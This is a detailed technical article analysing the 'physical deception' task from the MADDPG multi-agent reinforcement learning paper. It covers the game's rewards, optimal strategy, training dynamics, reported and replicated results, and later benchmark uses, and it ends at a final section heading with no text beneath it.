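# Learned deception in the MADDPG physical deception task

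## The game, its rewards and the best way to play it

The physical deception task is a small simulated game that Lowe, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) to test MADDPG, a new training method. Two agents that knew which of two landmarks was their target learned to cover both, which gave an adversary watching them little hint of which one was the target. After Lowe and colleagues trained all three agents with MADDPG, one of the pair was at the target in 94.4% of test episodes and the adversary was there in 39.2%.

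MADDPG is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. At each time step an agent (here a disc on a flat surface) receives an observation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In this game each policy is a small neural network with two layers of 64 units, and training adjusts the network so that the agent collects more reward over an episode, one full round of the game. Later rewards count for less because Lowe and colleagues multiplied each reward by 0.95 for every step before it. A reward at the last of 25 steps is therefore worth a little under a third of the same reward at the first.

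The words "knows" and "wants", which are common in descriptions of such games, refer here only to an agent's inputs and rewards. An agent knows the target if its network receives the target's position, and it wants to reach the target if its reward rises as it gets closer.

### Where the game comes from

The setting is a few months older than the game. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, built a two-dimensional world of moving particles and fixed landmarks to test whether agents would develop a language if they needed one to coordinate. Each agent had a private goal, which might be for another agent to go to a certain landmark. All the agents shared a single reward, so they had a reason to communicate their private information and gained nothing by keeping it secret.

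Mordatch and Abbeel also co-wrote the MADDPG paper, which kept the particles and landmarks but let agents have different observations, different policies and conflicting rewards. Physical deception is one of six games in the paper, which describes it in a single paragraph. The exact rules are only in the code, OpenAI's *Multi-Agent Particle Environment* (2018), where the game is a file of about 140 lines called `simple_adversary.py`.

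OpenAI no longer updates that code and directs users to PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent games from the Farama Foundation, which maintains open-source reinforcement learning software. The particle games now have their own package. Its documentation, the Farama Foundation's *MPE*, mentions several minor fixes to the original games, including "making the rewards consistent". One of these changes affects how the adversary should play. Researchers still use the game. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, used it to test a method for one player to infer another's reward function while playing against it.

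### The board and what each side sees

The standard game has two cooperating agents (the team), one adversary and two landmarks. At the start of each episode, the code places all five at random positions in a square of side 2 and picks one landmark at random as the target, leaving the other as a decoy. An episode lasts 25 steps, and at each step an agent can push itself left, right, up or down, or do nothing. Speed builds up gradually against drag. The constants in the code imply that an agent starting at rest needs about eight steps to travel a distance of 1 horizontally or vertically, so getting into position can easily take a third of an episode.

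Collisions are turned off, so agents pass through one another and through the landmarks. They also cannot send messages. In keep-away, another game in the same paper, one side pushes the other off the target. Here the team cannot physically hold the adversary back, and can influence where the adversary goes only through what the adversary sees.

The adversary observes eight numbers, which are the horizontal and vertical offsets from its own position to each of the two landmarks and each of the two cooperating agents. A cooperating agent observes the same kind of offsets to the landmarks and the other two agents, plus two more numbers that give the offset to the target. Since the target is one of the landmarks, these two numbers repeat a pair the agent already has. The repetition shows the agent which landmark is the target, and this is the team's only advantage. The code colours the target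 green for human viewers. It also collects the landmarks' colours when building an observation, but doesn't include them in the observation the agents receive.

Velocities are missing too. The description at the top of the Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_adversary.simple_adversary* wrongly lists a cooperating agent's own position and velocity among its inputs. The function further down returns neither, and the current documentation page, the Farama Foundation's *Simple Adversary*, no longer lists them. According to the same page, newer settings can limit how many landmarks or other agents each agent sees, and tight limits may make coordinated coverage impossible because an agent cannot cover a landmark it does not see.

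The lack of velocities matters more because the policies have no memory. Mordatch and Abbeel had given their agents a memory, but Lowe and colleagues used feed-forward networks, which compute each action from the current observation alone. Unlike a person watching a video of the game, the adversary therefore cannot see that an agent is speeding towards one landmark, or compare where an agent is now with where it was a moment ago.

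### The rewards

Write d_team for the distance from the target to whichever cooperating agent is nearest to it, and d_adv for the distance from the target to the adversary. In OpenAI's code the rewards at each step are:

- team: −d_team + d_adv
- adversary: −(d_adv)²

Both members of the team receive the same reward. Of their two distances to the target, only the shorter one counts, so once one agent is on the target, the other's position has no direct effect on the reward. The formula gives the team nothing for standing on the decoy, so covering it helps only if it changes where the adversary goes. A comment in the file mentions the "minimum agent distance to each landmark", which would directly reward spreading out, but the formula beneath it uses only the target. The comment may be left over from cooperative navigation, another of the six games, where the stated aim is to cover every landmark.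 OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate* (2017), described the agents as "learning to split up to hide their intended location". The reward formula supports this description insofar as splitting up could help the team only by hiding the target.

The two sides' interests conflict, but the game is not zero-sum, because one side's gain does not equal the other's loss. When an agent is on the target and the adversary is half a unit away, the team gets 0.5 and the adversary gets −0.25. The maintained version does not square the adversary's distance, so the adversary gets −d_adv, which is also how Mao and colleagues write the reward. The two rewards then always add up to −d_team, so they are exact opposites whenever the team has an agent on the target.

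OpenAI's file also includes a cruder scheme, switched off by default, that gives a flat 5 points for being within 0.16 of the target. The distance-based scheme is easier to learn from because even a clumsy move in the right direction raises the reward.

This example shows which play scores best under the formulas. It assumes the landmarks are 1 apart, which is close to the average for random placement in this square, and ignores the time agents spend travelling.

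| Where everyone ends up | Team reward per step | Adversary reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| An agent goes to the target and the adversary follows it | 0 | 0 |
| Both agents go to the decoy and the adversary follows them | 0 | −1 |
| The agents split and the adversary waits at the midpoint | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| The agents split and the adversary picks the decoy | 1 | −1 |
| The agents split and the adversary picks the target | 0 | 0 |

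The team's reward is the adversary's distance from the target minus the distance of the team's nearest agent. If both agents lure the adversary to the decoy, these distances cancel and the team gains nothing. Splitting up avoids the penalty because one agent stays at the target.

The last three rows also show why an adversary with no information should not guess. Under the squared penalty, it loses an average of 0.5 per step if it picks a landmark at random, but only 0.25 if it waits in the middle. The team's reward averages 0.5 in both cases.

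### The best play

Lowe and colleagues did not publish an analysis of ideal play. The independent calculation below is based on the reward formulas in the code and still leaves out travel time.

Call the landmarks A and B, let D be the distance between them, and suppose that the adversary gives A a probability p of being the target. Any position off the line between the landmarks is farther from both than the nearest point on the line, so the adversary should stand somewhere on it, at a distance x from A. Its expected penalty is

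p·x² + (1 − p)·(D − x)²

which is smallest where the derivative is zero, that is, where p·x = (1 − p)(D − x). The solution is x = (1 − p)D. An adversary that is certain of A stands on A, one that leans towards A stands nearer to A, and one with no idea stands halfway.

How far does that leave it from the target? Assume that its probabilities are accurate on average, so that among all the occasions on which it gives A a probability of 0.7, A really is the target 70% of the time. With probability p the target is A, at a distance of (1 − p)D, and with probability 1 − p it is B, at a distance of pD. The expected distance is

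p(1 − p)D + (1 − p)pD = 2p(1 − p)D

The expected distance peaks at p = 1/2, where it equals D/2. Against such an adversary, the team can do no better than full concealment, with one agent on the target and the pair's positions giving no evidence for either landmark. Trying to plant a false belief does not help. If the adversary is 90% sure of A whenever it sees a certain arrangement, and its confidence is accurate, then it is misled one time in ten and correctly informed the other nine, and the expected distance falls to 0.18D.

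The curve is flat near its top. At p = 0.6 the expected distance is still 0.48D, so a team that leaks a little information about the target loses very little reward and has only a weak incentive to stop.

The adversary should behave differently in the maintained version, which does not square the distance. Its expected penalty, p·x + (1 − p)(D − x), is linear in x, so its best position is on the more likely landmark. The expected distance is then D times the smaller of the two probabilities. This is still D/2 when the adversary has no information about the target, but a leak hurts the team more than it does with the square, and at p = 0.6 the expected distance falls to 0.4D. At exactly p = 1/2, every point between the landmarks is equally good for the adversary, so waiting in the middle is no better than guessing.

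Lowe and colleagues saw something similar to the midpoint result in another of their games, in which a speaker told a listener which of three landmarks to reach. When training failed, the listener ignored the speaker and moved to "the middle of all observed landmarks". If the penalty is the squared distance to the target and the listener has no information about which landmark that is, the average position of the landmarks is the best place to be.

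The figure of D/2 does not depend on the assumption about accurate probabilities. An adversary that ignores the team and stays at the midpoint is always D/2 from the target, and since −d_team is never above zero, the team's reward against it cannot exceed D/2. The team can also guarantee that the adversary is on average at least D/2 from the target, by taking positions that carry no information about which landmark is the target. The target is then equally likely to be A or B, and the adversary's distances to A and B add up to at least D wherever it stands.

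The team needs two agents to get this result. A single agent could hide the target only by staying off it, and the adversary could stand on top of the agent wherever it went, making d_team and d_adv equal and the reward zero.

Covering both landmarks does not by itself conceal the target. The adversary's eight numbers list the cooperating agents in a fixed order, so if the first agent always took the target, the adversary could learn to follow that agent. A screenshot of the episode would show both landmarks covered and would not reveal the problem. (The file for keep-away contains a disabled line that would shuffle this order for the adversary, but `simple_adversary.py` has no such line.) The agents therefore have to divide the landmarks by a rule that does not depend on which one is the target. For instance, the first agent could always take whichever landmark comes first in the code's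 list, or the two could choose the pairing that makes for the shorter trip.

A team that follows either rule moves exactly as it would if it didn't know which landmark was the target, and it still collects D/2 per step. Knowing the target could help somewhat early in an episode, when sending the closer agent there would earn reward sooner. But the more the team's movements depend on the target, the more the adversary can infer from them.

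All this applies to an adversary that plays well, but concealment may not be the team's best strategy against one that plays badly. Suppose the adversary always chased the first agent on its list. If that agent went to the decoy and its partner went to the target, the adversary would end up at the decoy every time. With the landmarks 1 apart, the team would collect the full reward of 1 per step until further training changed the adversary's behavior.

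## How the agents learned to split up

When the team splits up, one agent goes to the target and the other, the decoy agent, goes to the decoy. Going to the target is easy to learn because the team's reward rises as the nearest agent gets closer to it. The decoy agent has no such guidance, since its position affects the reward only by influencing the adversary.

That effect is delayed because all three agents act at the same time. The adversary can respond to the decoy agent's move only at the next step, and then needs several more steps to cover any distance. There may also be no effect. At the start of training the adversary's network is random and its movements have no useful connection with the team's, so going to the decoy gains nothing. Covering the decoy starts to help the team once the adversary has learned to follow the cooperating agents, probably from episodes in which they head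 for the target.

*Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2021) later added the missing guidance to a harder version of the game, in which the team gets a reward only when an agent reaches the target, a penalty when the adversary does, and zero otherwise. Each cooperating agent was assigned its own landmark and received an extra reward for approaching it. These agents learned to cover the landmarks and clearly outscored agents without the extra reward, although both groups trained with MADDPG. Xiao and colleagues wrote that without an assignment, agents "may get distracted and move towards different landmarks at different time steps". The evidence is indirect, because rare rewards also make it harder to learn about the target. The fixed assignment also happens to divide the landmarks in a way that does not reveal the target.

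### Changing opponents and noisy gradients

Lowe and colleagues describe two obstacles that arise when several agents learn together. One is that each agent learns while the others are changing. Suppose the decoy agent covers the decoy early in training and gains nothing because the adversary is still wandering at random. Later, when the adversary follows agents around, the same move would help. The record of the early attempt would then mislead a method that learns from stored experience.

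The other obstacle is noise. Policy gradient methods use sampled play to estimate the gradient, the direction of change in a policy's weights that raises expected reward fastest. With several agents, the reward for one agent's action also depends on what the others did, so the same action can look good in one sample and bad in the next.

Proposition 1 in the paper illustrates the problem using N agents that each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability and receive a reward only if they all choose alike. According to the proposition, the chance that a single sample gives a step in the right direction falls as 0.5^N. The proof actually uses a slightly different game, in which only "all choose 1" earns the reward. A sample then helps only if every agent chooses 1. The chance of this is 1 in 4 with two agents, 1 in 8 with three and about 1 in 1,000 with ten. In every other sample the reward is zero,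 so the estimated gradient is zero and the policies don't change. The change of game matters because if "all choose 0" earned the same reward, the two outcomes would push the policies equally in opposite directions, so the true gradient would be zero and there would be no right direction to step in.

Lowe and colleagues call the example "somewhat artificial". It also differs quite a bit from the physical deception task, where the agents receive a distance-based reward at every step.

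### MADDPG step by step

MADDPG builds on DDPG, which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* for single agents, such as simulated robots. DDPG trains a policy and a second network, the critic, which estimates how much future reward an action will bring. To use DDPG with several agents, researchers give each agent its own policy and critic, and each agent treats the others as part of its surroundings.

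In MADDPG, each agent still has its own policy, which receives only that agent's observation, but its critic receives the observations and actions of all the agents. An action in these games can be encoded as five numbers, one for each possible move. With this encoding, a cooperating agent's critic in physical deception takes 15 numbers as input under DDPG and 43 under MADDPG. With four cooperating agents and four landmarks, the MADDPG critic would take 113. Lowe and colleagues called this growth a downside of their method, and *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026) limits it by giving each critic information from only the k nearest agents.

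Training repeats these steps:

1. Each agent i receives its observation o_i and takes the action μ_i(o_i) plus some random noise, where μ_i is its policy. The noise makes the agent try actions that the policy alone would not choose.
2. A memory called the replay buffer stores all the observations (together written x), all the actions a_1, …, a_N, all the rewards r_1, …, r_N and the next observations x′. The buffer holds a million of these records.
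3. After every 100 new records, the program draws a random batch from the buffer and adjusts each critic so that its estimates come closer to a target value.
4. The program changes each policy in the direction that raises its critic's estimate.
5. The program moves a slowly changing copy of every network a little closer to the current version.

The third step reduces the critic's loss, a measure of its error:

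L_i = average of [Q_i(x, a_1, …, a_N) − y_i]²

y_i = r_i + γ·Q_i′(x′, a_1′, …, a_N′)

Here Q_i is agent i's critic, and y_i is the target value (which has nothing to do with the target landmark). The value y_i consists of the reward the agent actually received, r_i, plus an estimate of everything that comes later, multiplied by the discount γ = 0.95. The slow copy of the critic, Q_i′, makes that estimate. Its inputs are the next observations and the actions a_j′ = μ_j′(o_j′) that the slow copies of all the policies would take in response to them. (The 2017 paper leaves out the mark on o_j′ that identifies it as the next observation. Roy, Barde and colleagues (2020), in *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, print the corrected formula.)

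The fourth step follows the policy gradient:

∇_θi J_i ≈ average of [∇_θi μ_i(o_i) · ∇_ai Q_i(x, a_1, …, a_i, …, a_N)], with a_i = μ_i(o_i)

J_i is the agent's expected total reward, θ_i is the weights of its policy, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the quantity written after it. The right-hand factor is how the critic's estimate would change if agent i pushed slightly differently while the others did what the buffer recorded. The left-hand factor is how to change the weights to produce that different push.

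Training uses slow copies because a critic helps produce its own target value. If the target moved with every update, errors could compound, and Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning was often unstable without the copies. The update is θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′, where θ is a current weight and θ′ is its slow copy. Lowe and colleagues set τ to 0.01, so each update closes 1% of the gap between the two, and closing half of it would take 69 updates. They also used a learning rate of 0.01, which sets the size of each change to the current weights. For physical deception, they repeated the training with 10 different random seeds.

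The main argument for the larger critic is that the opponents' policies change during training. When a critic receives every agent's action, what happens next doesn't depend on the policies that produced those actions. A record of the adversary pushing left therefore still shows what that push does, even after the adversary's policy has changed. Later rewards do depend on the policies, so the critics have to keep learning as the policies change.

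### Tracing an update for the decoy agent

In this game, a cooperating agent already observes the target and everyone's position. The larger critic therefore gives it only one new kind of information, the other agents' actions. (The adversary's critic gains more, because the team's observations reveal the target.)

Suppose the landmarks are 1 apart, one cooperating agent is on the target, and the adversary is halfway between the landmarks, with the decoy agent also near the middle. The buffer contains two records of this situation, one in which the decoy agent pushes towards the decoy and one in which it pushes towards the target. The adversary does nothing in either, so the team's reward is 0.5 both times and doesn't favor either push.

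The difference comes from the second part of y_i. The program passes the next observations to the slow copy of the adversary's policy. If that policy tends to follow the cooperating agents, the adversary pushes harder towards the target when both agents are on that side. The decoy agent's critic receives this push as an input, so it can easily learn that the push is bad for the team, whose reward falls as the adversary gets closer to the target. The slow critic might return 6.0 for the record in which the agent moved towards the decoy and 5.8 for the other (both numbers are invented). The target values are then 0.5 + 0.95 × 6.0 = 6.2 and 0.5 + 0.95 × 5.8 = 6.01. After enough updates, the critic gives a higher value to pushing towards the decoy, and the policy gradient makes that push more likely.

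A DDPG critic does not take the adversary's action as input. It can still learn from average outcomes that the adversary tends to stay away from the target when the decoy agent is in certain positions, but the replay buffer mixes data from the current adversary with data from older versions that behaved differently. If the adversary rushes to the target just as the decoy agent makes a good move, the critic cannot attribute the lower reward to the right action.

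This account is consistent with the algorithm, but Lowe and colleagues did not trace the agents' learning this way. They only hypothesised that older methods fail because of "the lack of a consistent gradient signal". Their example was the speaker-listener game, in which the speaker is penalised for a correct message if the listener moves the wrong way.

The account also depends on the agents trying to split up. Roy and colleagues point out that a centralised critic (one that receives every agent's observations and actions) cannot steer agents towards a joint behaviour until they have come across it by chance. In this game the agents probably come across splitting up easily, because with only two landmarks and random starting positions, the cooperating agents should often be near different landmarks.

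*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) proved that once critics have fully learned the values of the current policies, centralised and decentralised critics give the same policy gradient on average, and the centralised critic's gradient is at least as noisy. Lowe and colleagues had suggested that a centralised critic's extra inputs make the gradient less noisy. In one of the 2021 paper's examples, an agent that chooses cereal gets 3 if its partner brings milk and 0 if the partner brings vodka. If the partner brings each half the time, a decentralised critic always values cereal at 1.5, while a centralised critic values it at 3 or 0 depending on the partner's choice. The policy cannot know that choice, so it has to average out the difference.

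The proof covers cooperative games with a shared reward and policies that choose at random, so it does not apply directly to MADDPG in a game with an adversary. Lyu and colleagues also expect centralised critics to learn more stably while the policies are still changing, which is the benefit described above. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a broader analysis, found no type of critic to be "a clear winner on all tasks".

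MADDPG's critics can also overestimate the value of an action, which leads the policy to favour it. *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) used two centralised critics to counter this, and the resulting agents beat MADDPG agents in head-to-head games of physical deception.

### What the DDPG agents did instead

Lowe and colleagues compare the methods using pictures of play at steps 0, 5 and 25. The MADDPG agents cover both landmarks. With DDPG, one agent "greedily pursues" the target with the adversary behind it, while the other "scatters" and ends up at neither landmark.

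This is roughly what we would expect from the credit problem. The agent that heads for the target has learned the part of the task that earns reward directly. Its partner does not seem to have learned a useful role.

### What the method does not contain

Nothing in MADDPG represents how likely the adversary thinks each landmark is to be the target. The critics estimate reward, and the policies output pushes. After training, each cooperating agent runs on its policy alone, without a critic. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the agents act on their observations together with "their predictions of other agents behaviors", but the policies have no separate component that makes such predictions.

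During training, the agents do not need to predict one another either. The formula for y_i uses every agent's actual policy, so the team's critics learn with direct access to a copy of their opponent's policy. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) argues that MADDPG's formula requires this access but that centralised critics in general do not. Lowe and colleagues also offered a version in which each agent learns approximations of the others' policies, and it worked about as well in the speaker and listener game. Those approximations predict what another agent will do but do not estimate what it believes. By contrast, *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used a variant of physical deception to study agents with an added incentive to model what others believe.

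A team trained against a single adversary may also learn to exploit that adversary's habits and then do badly against an adversary without them. To guard against this, Lowe and colleagues proposed policy ensembles, in which each agent has several sub-policies (two or three in their experiments) and uses a randomly chosen one in each episode. Each sub-policy has its own replay buffer. Because its opponents vary from episode to episode, an agent gains less from a trick that works against only one of them.

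## What the experiments measured, and what replication found

Lowe and colleagues tested every pairing of a MADDPG or DDPG team with a MADDPG or DDPG adversary, first with two landmarks and then in a larger game with four landmarks and four cooperating agents. After training, they averaged the results over 1,000 further iterations. A side's success rate is the share of episodes in which it was near the target. The team counts as near the target if at least one of its agents is.

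| Landmarks | Team | Adversary | Team success | Adversary success | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% | 39.2% | 55.2 |
| 2 | MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% | 16.4% | 75.8 |
| 2 | DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% | 59.0% | 9.9 |
| 2 | DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% | 38.6% | 36.1 |
| 4 | MADDPG | MADDPG | 81.5% | 28.3% | 53.2 |
| 4 | MADDPG | DDPG | 69.6% | 19.8% | 49.4 |
| 4 | DDPG | MADDPG | 35.7% | 32.1% | 3.6 |
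| 4 | DDPG | DDPG | 18.4% | 35.8% | −17.4 |

MADDPG teams reached the target more often than DDPG teams against both adversaries, by 17 to 26 percentage points with two landmarks and by 45 to 52 points with four. With two landmarks, the MADDPG adversary's success rate was also 20 to 23 points higher than the DDPG adversary's. With four, it was 8.5 points higher against a MADDPG team but 3.7 points lower against a DDPG team. The paper does not report how much the results varied between training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. It also does not specify whether the two sides in a pairing trained together or were paired only at test time.

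### The 94% figure

In the main text, Lowe and colleagues write that MADDPG agents "successfully deceive the adversary by covering all of the landmarks" about 94% of the time. But in the caption of their results table, they define success as being within "a small distance" of the target, without giving the distance. An episode therefore counts as a success for the team even if the second agent is far from the decoy, or if the adversary is also at the target. They don't report how often the team covered both landmarks.

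The adversary's success rate comes closer to measuring whether the strategy worked. The MADDPG adversary was away from the target in 60.8% of episodes against the MADDPG team. The two sides' success rates in that pairing add to 133.6%, so both were near the target in at least 33.6% of episodes.

Lowe and colleagues also write that DDPG teams were "unable to deceive MADDPG adversaries in any scenario" and, with four landmarks, did not deceive even DDPG adversaries. They seem to judge deception by the difference between the team's and the adversary's success rates, which is also small when a team hides the target well but is bad at reaching it. In the four-landmark game between DDPG agents, four agents that knew the target reached it in only 18.4% of episodes. The adversary's 35.8% is not especially high, since choosing a landmark at random would give it at least 25%, so the team's main problem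 was reaching the target. With two landmarks, a DDPG adversary succeeded in 38.6% of episodes against the DDPG team, almost the same as the 39.2% in the MADDPG pairing.

### Ensembles

Lowe and colleagues tested their policy ensembles with another measure, the average number of steps the adversary spent at the target over 1,000 trials with two landmarks.

| | Single-policy team | Ensemble team |
|---|---|---|
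| Single-policy adversary | 4.25 | 4.10 |
| Ensemble adversary | 5.55 | 4.44 |

Having an ensemble gained the adversary 1.3 steps against a single-policy team but only 0.34 against an ensemble team. This would make sense if a single-policy team gave away clues that a more versatile adversary could use. But the count also depends on how early the adversary arrives, so it doesn't show how often the adversary found the target. (The main text lists cooperative navigation among the ensemble tests and leaves out physical deception. This is probably a slip, because cooperative navigation has no adversary.)

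### Google's replication

Google (2018) published a notebook that repeats the two-landmark experiment. Its author trained both sides together for 60,000 episodes per run, with several runs for each pairing, and then measured distances at the last step of about 1,000 test episodes per run. The author plotted success rates over a range of distance thresholds and chose 0.4, which gave results similar to those in the original table.

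| Team | Adversary | Team, original | Team, replication | Adversary, original | Adversary, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% | 94.7% | 39.2% | 34.0% |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% | 94.8% | 16.4% | 31.9% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% | 44.6% | 59.0% | 34.0% |
| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% | 52.5% | 38.6% | 35.6% |

The MADDPG teams' results were similar in the replication. The DDPG teams did worse than in the original, and the notebook's author noticed that their rewards varied more from run to run. The adversaries' results changed most. They ranged from 16.4% to 59.0% in the original but stayed between 32% and 36% in the replication, whichever methods the two sides used.

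The row for DDPG teams against MADDPG adversaries seems to include a run from the wrong pairing. It pools five runs, and the last file, `simple_adversary_md4`, is named as a run with a MADDPG team and a DDPG adversary. The notebook's plots for DDPG teams against MADDPG adversaries use `simple_adversary_dm4` instead. If the `md4` run was typical of its own pairing, the correct success rate for the DDPG team would be about 32% rather than 45%, and the adversary's rate would hardly change.

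A threshold of 0.4 is generous, because the landmarks have a radius of 0.08 and the agents 0.15, so an agent can count as being at the target without touching it. The code's unused flat-reward scheme has a tighter cutoff of 0.16. However, the benchmarking function in the Farama Foundation's version of the code returns squared distances, so applying the 0.16 cutoff to its output would be equivalent to using a distance threshold of 0.4. This may be how Lowe and colleagues arrived at their results, or it may be a coincidence.

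There is at least one other reimplementation, *maddpg rllib*, which uses the RLlib reinforcement learning library. Its developers found performance similar to OpenAI's MADDPG code on six of seven particle games, including physical deception.

### What an uninformed adversary would score

The adversary's 34% success rate isn't enough to show whether the team fooled it most of the time. We also need to know how an adversary with no information about the target would score. Neither Lowe and colleagues nor Google gave this baseline, but the landmarks are placed simply enough that we can calculate it.

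For two landmarks placed at random in the game's square, the chance that they are less than a distance r apart is F(r/2), where

F(d) = πd² − 8d³/3 + d⁴/2

for d up to 1. An adversary at the midpoint is half the landmarks' separation from the target. With a threshold of 0.4, it succeeds whenever the landmarks are less than 0.8 apart, and the chance of this is F(0.4), or 34.5%. An adversary that picks a landmark at random is right half the time. When it is wrong, it still succeeds if the landmarks are less than 0.4 apart, so its success rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × F(0.2), or about 55%.

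| Where the adversary ends up | Success at threshold 0.4 | Success at threshold 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Always at the decoy | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| Always at the midpoint | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| At a random landmark | 55.3% | 50.9% |
| Best possible without information | 67.2% | 53.5% |

The last row is for an adversary that stands at the midpoint between the two landmarks if that is within the threshold of both, and otherwise picks one. None of the adversaries were trained to meet the threshold, because their reward depended on distance. Under the original squared penalty, an adversary with no information does best at the midpoint.

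All four replicated adversaries scored close to the midpoint figure, so they look uninformed rather than misled. An adversary that believed the decoy was the target would have scored much lower. They also did no better against DDPG teams, which left the target uncovered in about half of episodes or more. This suggests they may have learned to wait in the middle regardless of what the team did, in which case covering both landmarks made little difference to them.

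The success rate cannot settle this, because an adversary that always went to a landmark and chose the wrong one 73% of the time would also score 34.5%. At a threshold of 0.1, that adversary would succeed in about 27% of episodes and the midpoint adversary in about 3%, so the notebook's plots of success against threshold could help tell them apart. Confirming whether an adversary was responding to the team would require trajectories, ideally from episodes that start with the landmarks in the same places and differ only in how the team moves.

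The original results are harder to interpret without knowing the threshold. An adversary waiting at the midpoint would score the 39.2% in the MADDPG pairing if the threshold were 0.43, but would score the DDPG adversary's 16.4% if it were 0.26. If Lowe and colleagues used one threshold throughout, at most one of these adversaries was waiting at the midpoint.

If the threshold was around 0.4, the adversary's 16.4% score is the only result in either experiment that suggests the team might have led it to the wrong landmark. But an adversary that never moved from its random starting position would score only 10.5%, so this adversary may have just played badly. Google's adversary in the same pairing scored 31.9%.

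The MADDPG adversary probably did read the positions of the DDPG agents, however. It scored 59.0% against the DDPG team, 20 points more than against a MADDPG team, and an adversary that ignored the team should score about the same against any team. Reading the positions would also fit the published picture of an adversary following the agent that heads for the target. The evidence isn't conclusive, because at a threshold of 0.4 an adversary could in principle reach 67% without any information. At thresholds below about 0.27, an adversary without information could not reach 59.0%.

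### Later use as a benchmark

Other researchers have mostly used the game to compare training methods. *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2019) introduced PR2, a method in which each agent estimates how its opponents would respond to its possible actions. Unlike MADDPG, PR2 does not give agents access to their opponents' actual policies during training. In competitive particle games, PR2 agents lost to MADDPG opponents but beat those from every other method in the comparison. They did "particularly bad" at physical deception. The scores appear only in a bar chart.

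Wen and colleagues think the MADDPG opponents had already learned the PR2 agents' deceptive strategy during training, because MADDPG's critics had access to the PR2 policies. They did not test this explanation. It requires that the PR2 agents' movements gave some clue to the target, since knowing the strategy of a team that fully conceals the target would not help the adversary. If the movements gave no clue, the PR2 team must have lost reward for another reason, such as being slow to reach the target.

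*MAVIPER* (2022) came closer to measuring what Lowe and colleagues had described. It trained small decision trees, which are easier for people to interpret than neural networks, to imitate MADDPG agents. The team succeeded only if its two agents covered both landmarks at the same time, and the adversary succeeded if it reached the target at any point in the episode. The team's criterion is a stricter test of its positions, although covering both landmarks for a single step is enough to pass.

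Teams whose decision trees copied the MADDPG agents' actions had a success rate of 0.24 against a range of opponents. A more selective method that still trained each agent's tree separately reached 0.33. The MAVIPER method, which trains the trees jointly, scored 0.44 higher, or about 0.77. Each MAVIPER agent most often based its decisions on its position relative to one landmark, while its partner used the other. In the separately trained teams, both agents mostly used the target's position, and *MAVIPER* points out that this makes the target easier to infer. A fixed division of the landmarks is one of the rules that can hide the target completely, so the result is useful evidence of how a team might do it, although the original networks may have worked differently from the trees.

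The adversary's trees did about equally well with or without the more elaborate methods. The authors took this to mean that the adversary's best strategy may be simple. That strategy could be waiting at the midpoint, but it could also be following one of the agents.

*Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* changed the rules more. Neither side knows the target at the start, and the cooperating agents must infer it from a weighted sum of their distances to it. The episode ends early if the adversary reaches either landmark. The researchers trained all the agents to guess the target, and in some runs gave one side an extra reward for predicting the other agents' guesses. The team's average reward was 2.21 when neither side had this incentive, 2.76 when the team had it and 1.64 when the adversary had it. The adversary's rewards in the same three cases were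 −15.17, −17.78 and −14.01.

Agents trained with MAPPO, which like MADDPG uses a centralised critic, drifted towards separate landmarks even when they made no guesses about the target or one another. Splitting up therefore requires neither MADDPG nor an explicit model of beliefs. Teams with the extra incentive sometimes swapped landmarks during an episode. The adversary's network produced an explicit guess, so the experiment could have shown directly whether the team left the adversary unsure or convinced it of something false, but the published results include only rewards and descriptions of the agents' movements.

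Two papers from 2026 also report rewards. In one, Mao and colleagues compared their inference method with ordinary training, in which both sides know their own rewards. Ordinary training gave the team a total of 5.03 and the adversary −18.91, and the new method came close, with 4.84 and −19.53. In the same table, a method based on the false assumption that the two sides share a reward function scored higher for both, with 7.59 for the team and −13.05 for the adversary, although they describe ordinary training as the best achievable performance.

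This is possible because the two rewards add up to minus the distance between the target and the team's nearest agent. If the totals cover the same episodes, that distance added up to 13.9 under ordinary training and 5.5 under the method with the wrong assumption. The team used as the standard was apparently far from the target for much of the game, and its reward is a poor measure of how well it hid the target.

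Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, used three cooperating agents and 80-step episodes, and rewarded the team only at the end of each episode. Their method rewards each agent for exploring in ways that complement its teammates, and it outscored a method that rewards agents for exploring individually. They gave all the agents, including the adversary, networks with memory, so the team has to hide more than it did in the 2017 experiment.

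Descriptions of the task have changed along with its rules. Aydeniz and colleagues describe the team as coordinating "to block the adversary", and *MAVIPER* describes "defenders" that must "protect" the landmarks. The released code turns collisions off, so agents cannot physically do either. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) presents covering all the landmarks as what the team should learn, although the code does not reward covering the decoy. The number of players also varies. *Hierarchical RNNs-Based Transformers MADDPG for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) describes a game with three cooperating agents and three landmarks, then reports the average reward of "the two" agents on that side.

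## Whether this is deception, and how the result has been cited

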